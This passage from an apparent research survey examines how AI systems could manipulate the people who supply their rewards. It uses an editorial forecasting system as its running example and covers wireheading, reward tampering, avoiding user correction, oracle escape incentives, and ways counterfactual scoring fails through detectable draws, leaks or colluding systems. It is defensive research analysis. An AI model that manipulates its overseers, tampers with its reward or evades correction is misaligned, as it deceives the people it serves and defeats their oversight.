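Other researchers treat influence on people as a separate problem. They often begin with wireheading, getting reward by interfering with whatever supplies it. The classic example is a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar that sent current into the reward centre of their brains. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one.

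The easy problem arises when a system predicts how much reward it will receive and acts to increase it, because the system then gains by taking over the scoring program. Designers can avoid this by having the system score each plan with the current program. A plan to hack the program then gets no higher score for the hack, because the unhacked version is used to evaluate it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) find it interesting that this one change removes the problem, when a capable reinforcement learner would keep working against every other safeguard.

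The hard problem is that the scoring program may have to refer to a person. If it judges plans by how much someone likes the results, the system can usually change what that person likes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. Even a system that never touched its scoring program could have a reason to hand out the drug, because people would then be easy to satisfy.

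Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this might be a confusion between use and mention. "Oslo is cold" uses a name, while "'Oslo' has four letters" mentions it. A system uses a scoring program when it judges its plans with it, and mentions the program when it aims for a high output from "the scoring program", whatever that program has become by then. Switching from mention to use solves the easy problem. The journal can't easily make the same switch with its editor, because nobody has her judgement in a form a computer can run. Its objective has to mention her, as "whatever the editor decides", and that description still fits her after the notes have changed her. Demski and Garrabrant admit that the use/mention analysis doesn't obviously lead to a solution.

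Arbital's *User maximization* states a related rule about formulas. If designers tell a system to maximise X, and X includes an interaction with the user, they have told it to optimise the user. For example, a system that maximises the chance of carrying out its instructions can do better by getting easier instructions. Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, expects this incentive by default in any system whose goals involve steps that interact with people. The journal's formula looks like this:

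choose a forecast q and a note n to maximise the average of ln q(b)

Here b is the editor's decision. She reads the notes, so b depends on n, and the formula covers her decisions as well as the forecasts. If b were a constant, n would make no difference and the system could only improve q.

### A protected reward channel

The most direct protection is to put the reward channel out of the system's reach. The journal could seal each forecast when the system makes it, take the decisions from the letters that authors receive, and calculate the score on a separate computer. If this isolation holds, which Everitt and colleagues doubt, the system can no longer falsify the log. But it can still flatter the editor into accepting 95% of borderline papers, and the log will correctly record the better score.

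Securing the log could even create the incentive to change her. Before it was secured, the system could score a perfect 0 by overwriting its forecasts, whatever she decided. Afterward, the system can do better than −0.673 only by changing her.

A discussion under Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, raises the same difficulty as an engineering problem. Dai suggested keeping a system's output in protected storage and using a simple distance measure to compare it with a separately produced correct answer, the "training label". The researcher Alex Turner objected that the comparison still happens on physical equipment, which the system might find a way to affect. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, wouldn't optimise for that kind of hacking, and that the real worry was what goals a trained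 system ends up with.

Dai then separated two goals that training might produce. A system could minimise the *computed* error, meaning the number the grading equipment puts out, or the *actual* error, meaning the real distance between its output and the label. Only a system with the first goal would hack the equipment if it got the chance. The two systems behave identically in any training episode without hacking, so designers can't tell from those episodes which one they have.

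Dai first thought the second system was the safe one, but soon added that it could still reduce the actual error by changing the training label. In the editor's case, the label is her decision. Dai's system would have to break out of a sealed box to reach the label, while the journal's system only has to send notes it is already allowed to send. Dai concluded that designers seem to need a system that minimises the actual error as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does. Dai thought this was a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

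### A reward based on the system's model of the world

Another protection deals with false observations. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and stops driving because the bug makes it appear to have arrived. The scoring program is intact, but its input is wrong.

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a general version, the "delusion box", which lets a system replace its observations with any others it chooses. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) summarises their argument. A system receives the maximum reward of 1 every time with the box, and averages some lower reward r without it. If the system gives probability P to the box being real, trying to use the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The box is therefore the better choice once P is above 1/(2 − r), which is two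 thirds when r = 0.5. The system can bring P close to 1 by exploring.

Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion about a system whose reward comes from predicting its own observations, since the output of the box is easier to predict than the world. Of the systems they considered, this is the nearest to the editor's forecaster. (Hibbard's earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), cautions that their arguments are written formally but aren't complete proofs.)

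Hibbard's answer is to compute the reward from the system's best estimate of the state of the world. He explains it with his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs themselves, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would give him a false picture of how they are. For a machine, the formula is:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over z

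Here h is everything the system has done and observed, q is the model of the world it has learned, and z is one possible history of the things it can't see. The system works out how good each hidden history would be and weights that value by the history's probability. Doctoring an observation doesn't raise the result if the system knows it did so.

Hibbard tests the idea on a tiny artificial world with three on/off variables. The system can see two of them and gets a reward for matching the third. The variables mostly run through a fixed cycle of seven patterns, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The system can overwrite what it sees, but it would then miss the next irregular step and lose its place in the cycle, so it does better by leaving its observations unaltered.

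To keep the mathematics simple, Hibbard made the three variables independent of the system's actions. The system can therefore lose track of what it is trying to match but can't change it. However, the system could change an editor who reads the notes.

Suppose the journal adopts a model-based reward. If p is the system's estimate of the share of borderline papers that the editor accepts, and q is its forecast, the reward for an average paper is:

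p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

If the system falsifies the log, p stays at 0.6 because its model accounts for the falsification, and its best expected score is still −0.673. If it flatters the editor instead, it correctly infers that p has risen to 0.95, and a forecast of 0.95 has an expected score of −0.199. A less accurate model that missed the change would keep p at 0.6 and give the same forecast an expected score of only −1.229. A more accurate model therefore stops the system from gaining by falsifying the log, but it also rewards changing the editor more reliably.

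Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, found a gap in Hibbard's argument. Some utility functions value self-delusion directly, and defining them over the state of the world doesn't prevent this, because doctored sensors are part of that state. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider utility functions that depend only on the "inner state", which is everything except the distortion of the reward signal. In their chess example, the inner state includes the position on the board. The editor's standards would also be part of the inner state, so this restriction would rule out false sensors but not a changed editor.

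Everitt and colleagues set two main conditions for rewards of this kind. The scoring function must interpret the system's beliefs correctly, and the observations must at least sometimes reveal whether the system has done its task. The journal meets both, since the decision letters show what the editor decided. The system has an incentive to change her even when the protection works as intended.

It may also be difficult to make the reward refer to her decisions. Demski describes a system that learns what counts as building a bridge from examples that people have labelled. The hypothesis "whatever people labelled as a bridge in my training examples" will always fit those examples at least as well as the intended meaning. More examples can't correct this, because people would have to label the same case both yes and no. For the editor, the two meanings would be "what she decides" and "what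 the training records list as her decision". If the system learned the second, it would again have a reason to falsify records.

Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases in which the two meanings give different answers, although the system would then have to explain its concepts in terms people can understand. For example, the journal could ask about a case in which a clerk wrote down the wrong decision. If this worked, the system would be scored on her real decisions, and it would gain by changing them.

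In 2001 Hibbard proposed that AI systems learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and use it as their reward. He later recognised that such a system might alter people so that they expressed more happiness, since people are part of its environment. He kept the model-based approach, but changed it so that the system judges later outcomes by people's values from an earlier time.

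### Judging the future by the present objective

Current-utility optimization is the general form of the solution to Demski's easy problem. Everitt and colleagues trace it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their goals. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, and Θ_t the scoring rule in force at that time. At time k, a standard reinforcement learning system maximises the sum, over all later times t, of

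R(S_t; Θ_t)

while a current-utility optimizer maximises the sum of

R(S_t; Θ_k)

The two sums differ only in the subscript on Θ. The system can increase the first by making the later rules more generous, but the later rules don't appear in the second.

The rule may still change, for instance because a user corrects it, and the system will then act on a different rule from the one it used when it made its plans. Everitt and colleagues distinguish systems that plan around such changes from systems that choose each action as if today's rule would stay in force. They compare them on the grid described earlier, where the program starts out rewarding rocks, a user on one square can correct it to reward diamonds, and two tiles switch the rewards. The results are derived for systems that act optimally:

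| System | What it does about the rule | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Makes both rewards positive | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current-utility, plans around future changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Current-utility, ignores future changes | Neither avoids the user nor switches the rewards | Diamonds |

The system that plans ahead avoids the user because a correction would make it gather diamonds later, which is a mistake under its current rule. The system that ignores future changes has no reason to avoid the correction, so the user can change its rule, and it ends up doing what the designers intended.

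Now let the fixed rule be "the log score of the forecast at time t on whatever the editor decides at time t". The wording never changes. Suppose there are 50 borderline papers to come, and the notes need ten papers to take effect. During those ten the editor still accepts 60%, and afterwards she accepts 95%. The system can choose between three plans:

| Plan | Total by standard reinforcement learning | Total by current-utility optimization |
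|---|---|---|
| Forecast honestly and send no notes | −33.65 | −33.65 |
| Rewrite the scoring program to give 0 every time | 0 | −33.65 |
| Persuade the editor, then forecast 0.95 | −14.67 | −14.67 |

Current-utility optimization removes the whole benefit of rewriting the program. It doesn't affect the benefit of persuading the editor, so persuasion becomes the best of the three plans.

This is consistent with what Everitt and colleagues prove. Their result for systems that plan around future changes depends on three assumptions:

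- **The rule is private.** It can't directly affect the rest of the world. This would fail if, for example, a system changed its rule to convince others that it would cooperate.
- **The rule is uninformative.** It gives no clues about how the world will develop.
- **The rule is state-based.** The reward at time t depends on the state of the world at that time, and not on which rule is then in force.

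For systems that ignore future changes, they need only the first and the third.

All three can hold at the journal. The editor never sees the scoring program, the program contains no clues about how she will react to the notes, and the score depends only on forecasts and decisions. So the system has no incentive to alter the program, though it may have one to preserve the program if it plans around future changes. But the result concerns incentives to change Θ, and the editor is part of S. The system is supposed to earn its reward by acting on S, as when it pushes a diamond into the goal area. Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis to a fixed, intended task and leave open how to specify a good reward function.

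The journal could try to make the proof cover the editor by counting her standards as part of the rule. The system at time k would then judge every future forecast by her standards at time k, so it would gain nothing by flattering her. But the assumptions would then fit less well. Her standards aren't private, because they determine which papers appear and probably influence what authors write next. They may also be informative about how the field will develop. And if the score still uses what she decides at time t, it depends on her standards at time t, so the rule isn't state-based either. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings and recommend judging case by case how much this matters.

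A system that planned around future changes to her would also have a new incentive to keep her as she is. Suppose a colleague is about to convince her, with good arguments, that she should accept 95% of borderline papers. The system would later forecast 0.95, and by her present standards those forecasts would score −1.229 on average instead of −0.673, so it would have a reason to keep the colleague away from her. A system that ignored future changes would have no such reason, just as it has no reason to avoid the user on the grid.

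### Learning a fixed but unknown target

Sometimes designers can't write the objective down. In value learning, the system treats the true objective as unknown and tries to infer it from evidence, such as rewards or a person's actions.

A value learner can't judge everything by its present objective. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. The drone can find out at a small penalty, but doing so has no benefit by its present goals, which are split equally between the two places. To behave sensibly, it has to judge the plan to find out by the goals it will have once it knows where the customer is.

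But a system that judges plans by its later goals may gain by influencing those goals. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the person's feedback then becomes something the system optimises.

Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that assigns a 2/3 probability to the goal of avoiding a loss and a 1/3 probability to the goal of losing. A neutral result is worth 0 under both goals. Losing is worth −1 under the first and 1 under the second, so its expected value under the program's current beliefs is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. This is below 0, so the program should play for the neutral result.

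However, the program can also set its sensor to report a reward of 1 whatever happens. If it then loses and sees a reward of 1, it becomes certain that losing was the goal, because it can consider no other explanation. Losing is now worth 1, so the program has avoided the harder goal by manufacturing evidence for the easier one.

Their remedy is to allow only actions after which the rewards the program expects to see match those its beliefs about the true goal predict. Under this constraint, the program can't expect an action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, though it can still learn from what it sees. They compare this to checking the fridge for milk, where seeing milk should tell you it is there but deciding to look shouldn't. Setting the sensor would be like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. With the constraint, losing is worth −1/3 again. In a simulation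 with 20 states, a standard reinforcement learning system always chose a state whose doctored signal showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained system had only undoctored states to choose from.

Everitt and Hutter expect that designers could adapt this to systems that learn from what a person does or recommends. But in their model the true goal is a fixed function, and the system's actions can only affect the evidence about it. Language models can also affect the evidence about what people want. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The model writes the answers that people compare, and each comparison records which answer they preferred but not why. If the model's biased answers are also its best-written ones, training can strengthen the bias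 even if people's preferences haven't changed.

With the editor, the outcome depends on what the system treats as fixed. Suppose it initially thinks she is equally likely to be someone who accepts 30% of borderline papers or someone who accepts 90%. Without more information, its best forecast is 0.6, which scores −0.673 on average. If it learned which she was, it would average −0.611 in the first case and −0.325 in the second, or −0.468 overall.

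If the target is the standards the editor had before any notes, the system has a reason to leave her alone, at least until it has learned what it needs. If notes pushed both kinds of editor to accept 95% of papers, her decisions would no longer show which kind she had been, and the system would lose the chance to improve its average by 0.205. If the target is instead whatever she decides at the time, the same notes raise the average to −0.199, and the system doesn't need to know what she was like before. A safeguard against misleading evidence doesn't help in this case, because the evidence that she accepts 95% of papers is accurate.

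Everitt and colleagues have a related result for a system that learns a fixed intended reward directly. Under assumptions like the three above, the system's only incentive concerning the user's data is to make the data more informative. On the grid of rocks and diamonds, it goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows it can trust the correction.

Even a fixed target gives only limited protection. Everitt and colleagues mention that a system seeking information might forcefully interrogate the user. The designers also have to supply an account of how the person's behaviour relates to the true objective, because the system never observes that objective. They commonly assume that people act more or less rationally towards their goals. That assumption may not hold for someone the system has influenced, and a system that flattered the editor and then took the editor's decisions at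 face value would learn the wrong standards.

*Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing such designs by asking whether the system would gain from pressing a magic button that rewrote people's brains. Even a program that only picks out handwritten 9s can fail this test if people supply its corrections and its actions can influence them. A system scored on whatever the editor decides would gain 0.673 per paper from a button that made her accept every paper. If the system were instead scored on her earlier standards, it would gain nothing from the button and could lose information.

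The post's solution is to have the system predict its future corrections with a model, not necessarily a correct one, in which its actions have no influence on them. The post concedes that this is a strange sort of doublethink, and it closely resembles the pretence that Dai thought designers would need. It would also be awkward for the journal, because the system would have to assume when choosing notes that the editor will go on accepting 60% of papers whatever it sends, but its forecasts would be poor unless they took account of any effect the notes had actually had.

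### Whether the specification is at fault

Those who see both problems as tampering can reasonably reply that none of the protections has failed. The secure log was accurate, the model was correct, and the system gained nothing by rewriting its scoring program. The journal chose a bad objective. One of the current-utility systems on the grid keeps gathering rocks because its rule rewards them, but that is not an argument against protecting rules from tampering.

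On this view, the journal should fix the referent before applying the protections. If it scored all 50 forecasts against the editor's original standards, persuading her and then forecasting 0.95 would score a total of −55.89, compared with −33.65 for honest forecasts. Persuading her would bring no gain even if the system kept forecasting 0.6. Nearly all the remedies that Everitt and colleagues analyse already work in a similar way, replacing something the system could influence with either its present version or a hidden quantity the system can't affect.

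This reply seems right as a defence of the proofs. They show that certain incentives are absent under stated assumptions, and the changed editor doesn't contradict them. But accepting it means accepting that the protections aren't enough by themselves when the objective refers to a person. Pushing a diamond across a grid doesn't change what counts as a diamond, so that task already has a fixed referent. The journal would have to construct one by fixing the editor's standards, and then find out what an editor with those standards would have decided about papers she had never seen.

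"Whatever the editor decides" may also be a reasonable target. An author waiting for a decision wants to know what the editor will decide now, and a forecast of what the editor would have decided a year ago may be little use. Scoring forecasts on the editor's real decisions is a sensible way to make them accurate, as long as the system can't influence her. It becomes a bad objective when the same system also writes the notes. The journal could keep the objective and remove the influence, for example by withholding the notes, but the editor would then lose whatever help they gave her.

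## Scoring only on occasions when the person has not been influenced

Instead of withholding every note, the journal could withhold a few at random and score the system only on those papers. This is counterfactual evaluation, and for each paper it works as follows:

1. The system commits to its output (here a forecast and a note), and the journal seals a copy.
2. A random draw that the system can't predict decides whether this paper is a withheld episode.
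3. In a withheld episode, the editor decides without seeing the output. Otherwise she reads it first.
4. The journal scores the forecast if the episode was withheld. It gives no score for the other papers, and the system doesn't train on them.

In the formula from the previous section, the system chose a forecast q and a note n to maximise the average of ln q(b), and the editor's decision b depended on n. Now it maximises the average of

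ln q(b₀)

where b₀ is her decision on a paper whose note she hasn't seen. That decision can't depend on the note, so the system can raise its score on this paper only by improving q. Suppose a single note were enough to persuade her to accept 95% of borderline papers. A system that sent such a note and forecast 0.95 would average −1.229 on withheld papers, because she would still accept only 60% of them. An honest forecast of 0.6 would average −0.673.

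The score also gives the system no reason to write helpful notes. To get good notes, the journal has to train for them or check them some other way.

### Oracles whose answers nobody reads

The design comes from work on oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world through what people do after reading its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would bring it the maximum reward. Switching it off before anyone read the answer would remove the incentive to give that answer, but also any incentive to give a useful one.

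Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, relies on occasional "erasures", which are withheld episodes under another name. If F is the quantity people ask about and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is:

R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². Without an erasure, the oracle gets 0 and shuts down before anyone reads the answer, so it gains nothing from what readers do next. With an erasure, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system scores it against the actual value of F. The oracle therefore does best by stating the average value F would have if nobody read the answer.

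This only works for questions whose answers still become known after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if people also test the treatment in the erased cases. Imitation meets this condition easily, since the editor has to decide on every paper anyway.

They tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people read it, a company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction, so a prediction of 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The network trained only on episodes in which the prediction was erased before anyone read it, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on predictions that people read did not, because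 showing people a prediction that matched the unread profit raised the actual profit to 30% above the prediction.

Christiano proposed a similar arrangement, with a "human in the counterfactual loop", to reduce human supervision. For every decision, a machine predicts what a person would say if consulted, and it acts on the prediction. It still has to consult the person about a random few decisions, perhaps one in 100,000, to get data and to keep the person in practice. At the journal, the system would decide most papers itself and the editor would decide a random few. She would read no notes, though she might still pick up the system's standards from the papers the journal published.

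Dai argues that predicting what a person would say amounts to imitating that person, so Christiano's scheme is a counterfactual oracle applied to human imitation. In machine learning terms, an erasure means that an episode has been randomly selected for training, and the person may then see the question but not the system's output. Dai also objects to Armstrong and O'Rourke calling their designs "safe and useful", because several problems remain. For example, an imperfect imitation of a person might be human-like but have non-human values.

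In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains why the timing of the draw matters. The draw comes after the system has committed itself, so any case might turn out to be a training case. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't tell training cases from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the others. This guarantee covers only the system's behaviour, not that of the editor, who may behave differently when she has a note in front of her.

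### Forecasts for an editor who hasn't read them

When the editor reads a paper's note, an accurate forecast of what she would have done without reading it can poorly predict her actual decision. If one note could persuade her to accept 95% of such papers, forecasts of 0.6 would score −0.531 on average, while the best possible average is −0.199.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers this a basic flaw. People consult an oracle so that its answer can influence what they do, and once they have read the answer, the assumption that nobody has read it is false. Heitzig therefore wants answers that remain correct after publication. For the company that would have made 6, the answer would be 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

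Often several answers would remain correct, as with the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run, and an oracle that picks one is making a decision for the people who asked. Heitzig proposes reporting a range instead, calculated by a rule that leaves the oracle no choice. In simple cases, the range runs from the counterfactual answer, which is the uninfluenced value, to the value people would reach if they kept asking again after each answer. For the company, this would be 6 to 10.5, as long as investors react to a range as they would to some value inside it.

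*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps single answers but separates predicting from publishing. The predictor can estimate what would happen if people read a particular answer, but its training never rewards it for the effects of the answers it gives. When several answers would each come true if people read them, separate code chooses between them using written criteria that people can audit. A related overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes training questions of the form "How likely would this event be if the system answered q?", for various values of q. It acknowledges that evaluating such questions accurately is still an open problem.

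### One paper in ten

Suppose the journal withholds the output for 10% of borderline papers, so that it scores about 100 out of 1,000. With an honest forecast of 0.6, each score is either −0.511 or −0.916, with a standard deviation of about 0.199. The standard error of the average, which is its typical distance from the long-run figure, is therefore 0.199/√100, or about 0.02.

This is precise enough to catch a forecaster who always says 0.95 and averages −1.229, but not to distinguish one who always says 0.6 from one who always says 0.65, since their long-run averages differ by only about 0.005. If the journal withheld 1% of papers, the standard error would rise to about 0.06. At Christiano's rate of one in 100,000, the journal would need ten million papers to get 100 scores, so a rate that low suits only systems that can learn about the person from other sources.

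Withholding the notes also leaves the editor to decide 100 papers without help. If the notes help her catch errors, she will miss some in those papers, and the authors won't know that their paper was decided without notes.

### Carry-over from earlier notes

The editor remembers the notes she has read, so they still influence her on days when new ones are withheld. This effect is called carry-over, and the discussion so far has left it out by treating each paper as a fresh start.

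Suppose each note she reads closes 2% of the remaining gap between her acceptance rate and 95%. After k notes, she accepts this share of borderline papers, whether or not she sees a note that day:

0.95 − 0.35 × 0.98ᵏ

| Notes read so far | Papers she accepts on a withheld day | Best average score on a withheld day | Effect of reading one more note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.673 | 0.7 points |
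| 30 | 76% | −0.552 | 0.4 points |
| 90 | 89% | −0.340 | 0.1 points |
| 180 | 94% | −0.225 | under 0.1 points |

She reaches 90 notes after about 100 papers. By then, a system that forecasts 0.89 has an expected score of −0.340 on withheld papers, although she has seen neither its forecast nor its note for any of them. Over all 1,000 papers, the scored ones would average about −0.24. Target corruption would have improved the score even though the journal followed the procedure correctly throughout.

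The last column shows why the journal might not notice the cause. Comparing her decisions with and without notes would measure only the effect of one more note on someone who has already read all the others, even though the comparison looks like a well-designed randomised experiment. That effect never exceeds 0.7 percentage points, while the total effect after 90 notes is 29 points. With 100 withheld papers, the standard error of her acceptance rate is up to 5 points, so the comparison would almost certainly miss the effect.

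She could compare her acceptance rate with last year's, and she would notice a rise from 60% to 89%. But the rise might also mean that the papers had improved or that she had changed her mind for good reasons.

Carry-over is compatible with the argument that the system can raise its score on the present paper only through accuracy, because today's note can affect only the scores on later papers. The system has an incentive to influence those later scores only if its training credits an output with what happens in later episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that their designs depend on tasks remaining episodic. Even without that incentive, notes that happen to be persuasive will change the editor.

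Influence can also pass from one system to the next. Bengio and colleagues keep the effects of published predictions out of the current training run, but let people record those effects as ordinary observations in the dataset for a later run. A system trained on last year's decisions would learn to imitate the editor as she was after last year's notes had influenced her.

### Longer breaks and editors who never see a note

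The journal could wait for the influence to wear off before scoring. Suppose the editor loses 2% of the remaining shift with each paper she decides without a note. After 90 notes, she would need to decide about 170 papers in a row without help before her acceptance rate came within one point of 60%. Only then could scoring start, and it would have to stop again soon after the notes resumed. If she had learned a lasting habit from the notes, such as counting experiments instead of checking proofs, no break would be long enough.

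A long break also makes the withheld episodes easy to recognise. After a month without notes, the editor knows the journal is testing something, and the system may be able to tell from the dates of her decisions.

Another option is to score the system on an editor who never receives notes. This removes direct carry-over, but the system then learns to imitate someone else. If this second editor accepts 30% of borderline papers, forecasts of 0.3 would average −0.865 on the first editor's decisions, worse than the −0.673 the system could have got by learning about her. The second editor also never gets any help. The notes can still influence the second editor indirectly if the two discuss papers or the second reads what the first has accepted.

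A mixed scheme might be more practical. The journal could collect a few hundred unaided decisions from new editors before giving them notes, and use the unexposed editor to check whether standards were changing across the field. But the unaided decisions would gradually go out of date, so the journal would still have to decide how much of any later change to attribute to the notes.

### Calculating what the person would have done

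The journal could also calculate the uninfluenced decisions instead of observing them. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to compare possible answers, so people can read every real answer.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, with one copy of the world in which people read the answer and another in which nobody does. The score depends only on the second copy. No path runs from the answer through the real world to the score, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real world.

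Everitt and colleagues apply this idea to an objective that people update while the system runs. In the notation used earlier, a standard reinforcement learning system maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). With a counterfactual reward function, it instead maximises the sum of

R(S_t; Θ̃_t)

where Θ̃_t is the rule that would have been in force if the system had followed a fixed "safe" policy from the start. The designers choose this policy because it should influence people very little. The system still acts in the real world, but a calculation about a different history supplies the standard.

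On the grid of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The user would then correct the rule to reward diamonds. A system that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict this, so it gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that, under the earlier assumptions that the rule is private, uninformative and state-based, the system's only possible incentive concerning the real rule is to make that rule more informative about the counterfactual one.

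For the editor, the safe policy could be to send no notes. The system's score on each paper would then depend on what she would have decided if she had never received one. This removes the effect of all the earlier notes, not just today's. Her standards could still develop for other reasons. If a colleague would have persuaded her to accept more papers anyway, the score would reflect that change.

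But the calculation excludes every change that depends on the notes, including good ones. If a note taught her to spot a common statistical error, the system would still imitate an editor who misses it. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar drawback, that the system may ignore a real correction from the user if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a counterfactual learner on a version of their example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The mother's answer was correct, but the father was closer. The standard system learned to ask the father, and the counterfactual one the mother. The standard system did better by its own measure, but its true reward was only 2.45. They add that designers may have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely before a system can learn this way. The journal would likewise have to define "note"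 and "decision".

### Ignoring one route to the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe a method that removes only some of an action's effects from the score. They divide the world into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their main example of the delicate part is people's preferences. The system scores each action as if the delicate part had the value it would have had under some default action.

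At the journal, the editor's standards would be the delicate part, and sending no note would be the default. The system would evaluate a flattering note by the standards the editor would have had without it, so changing those standards would not raise the note's score.

The designers can estimate those standards in three ways. They can simulate how the editor would develop under a trusted policy, which is the most principled method but requires a good simulation. They can use a rule for how an editor's standards usually change. Or they can hold her standards fixed at a recorded value, which works if they wouldn't have changed much anyway.

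Their simplest example is a system trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path brings 10, but a person is blocking the short path. The system could push them into a river. A standard system pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific system treats the person's position as delicate, calculates that the short path would still be blocked, and takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, a forecaster could decline to change the editor but still adjust its forecasts when she changed for other reasons.

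The drawback of this flexibility is that if the journal updates the recorded standards after each paper, every accidental change becomes part of the next starting point. In the carry-over example, the system would have no incentive to send persuasive notes, but if it sent them for some other reason, the editor would still drift towards 95%.

Farquhar and colleagues found something similar when they simulated a content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. All three versions of the path-specific method slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

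They also tried a method from Krueger and colleagues that moves recommenders between separate groups of users. A recommender can't immediately benefit from changing the group it has just served, but it returns to that group later, so the method weakens the incentive to change users without removing it. Users' preferences changed less at first but more in the long run, apparently because the swapping also made the recommendations more accurate.

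For this reason, they say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove. An editor who reads notes from the same source on almost every paper may be less stable.

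*Constructive Alignment* suggests limiting influence directly. It compares a person's preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, and limits both the change in any single step and the total change. The editor's case shows why both limits are necessary. A limit of one percentage point per note would never stop a note, since none moves her by more than 0.7 points. A total limit of five points would stop the notes after the seventh. The journal would still have to choose the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* says the right choice depends on people's culture and stage of development.

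### Where the protection can fail

**The system can detect the draw.** If the journal withheld output only on Fridays, a system could forecast well on Fridays alone, and its scores would not measure its forecasts on other days. Christiano doubts that researchers will ever need a cryptographically secure random draw, but it would be a fairly easy precaution. A system that could influence the draw could also keep unpredictable papers out of the sample. The editor can detect the draw too, because she has no note to read. If she takes more care on those papers, or misses the help, the system learns to imitate an editor who knows that a note is missing. A neutral substitute note might reduce this effect, but it would also influence her.

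Withheld output can still leak. An assistant might mention the forecast, or the note might stay visible in another program. Suppose one withheld note in ten reaches the editor, and seeing a note raises her acceptance rate to 95%. She would then accept 63.5% of the withheld papers, and the best possible average score would improve from −0.673 to −0.656. This would restore the incentive to persuade her, even within a single episode. That 0.017 improvement is smaller than the standard error from 100 papers, so the journal probably couldn't detect the leak from the scores.

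**Several systems influence the same person.** Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle might anticipate this, and its best answer would then assume that people were going to read the second oracle's answer.

A commenter on Dai's post describes how the same thing could happen by accident. Suppose two companies each give the editor notes on papers, and each withholds 10% of its notes at random. When the first company withholds a note, she still reads the second company's note 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 papers, she decides only about 10 without either note. If both systems flatter her in the same way, each gets better scores because of the other's notes. The companies could prevent this by withholding notes on the same randomly chosen papers, but they would first have to know about each other.

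**The causal model is wrong.** The calculated versions require an accurate model of how notes affect the editor, though she never has to go without notes. Suppose each note closes 2% of the gap to 95%, but the model uses 1%. After 90 notes she accepts 89% of papers, and the model calculates that she would have accepted 81% without them. The correct figure is 60%, so the model counts 21 points as her own development when the notes caused them. The system would then imitate an editor who accepts 81% of papers.

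Experiments can't fully correct such a model because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they can't by themselves determine path-specific effects beyond a single step. Designers can calculate these effects in a simulation or with extra assumptions, but someone still has to choose the model's variables, and beliefs and standards are hard to observe. Everitt and colleagues have to assume that people respond to the same causes in the same way in the real history and the calculated one. That may be reasonable for an editor who has read ten notes. After several years of reading them, she might assess papers quite differently, and her old decisions would be weak evidence of how she would have developed without the notes.

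*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an extreme form of this problem. It suggests asking a predictor how likely an event is, assuming the predictor's output has no effect, for example because someone deletes it immediately. But if that assumption contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. The paper proposes having a second copy of the predictor check whether revealing the answer would cause harm. That check might stop the journal from publishing a dangerous forecast, but the journal still wouldn't know what the editor would have decided.

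## Scoring against a fixed record or model of the person

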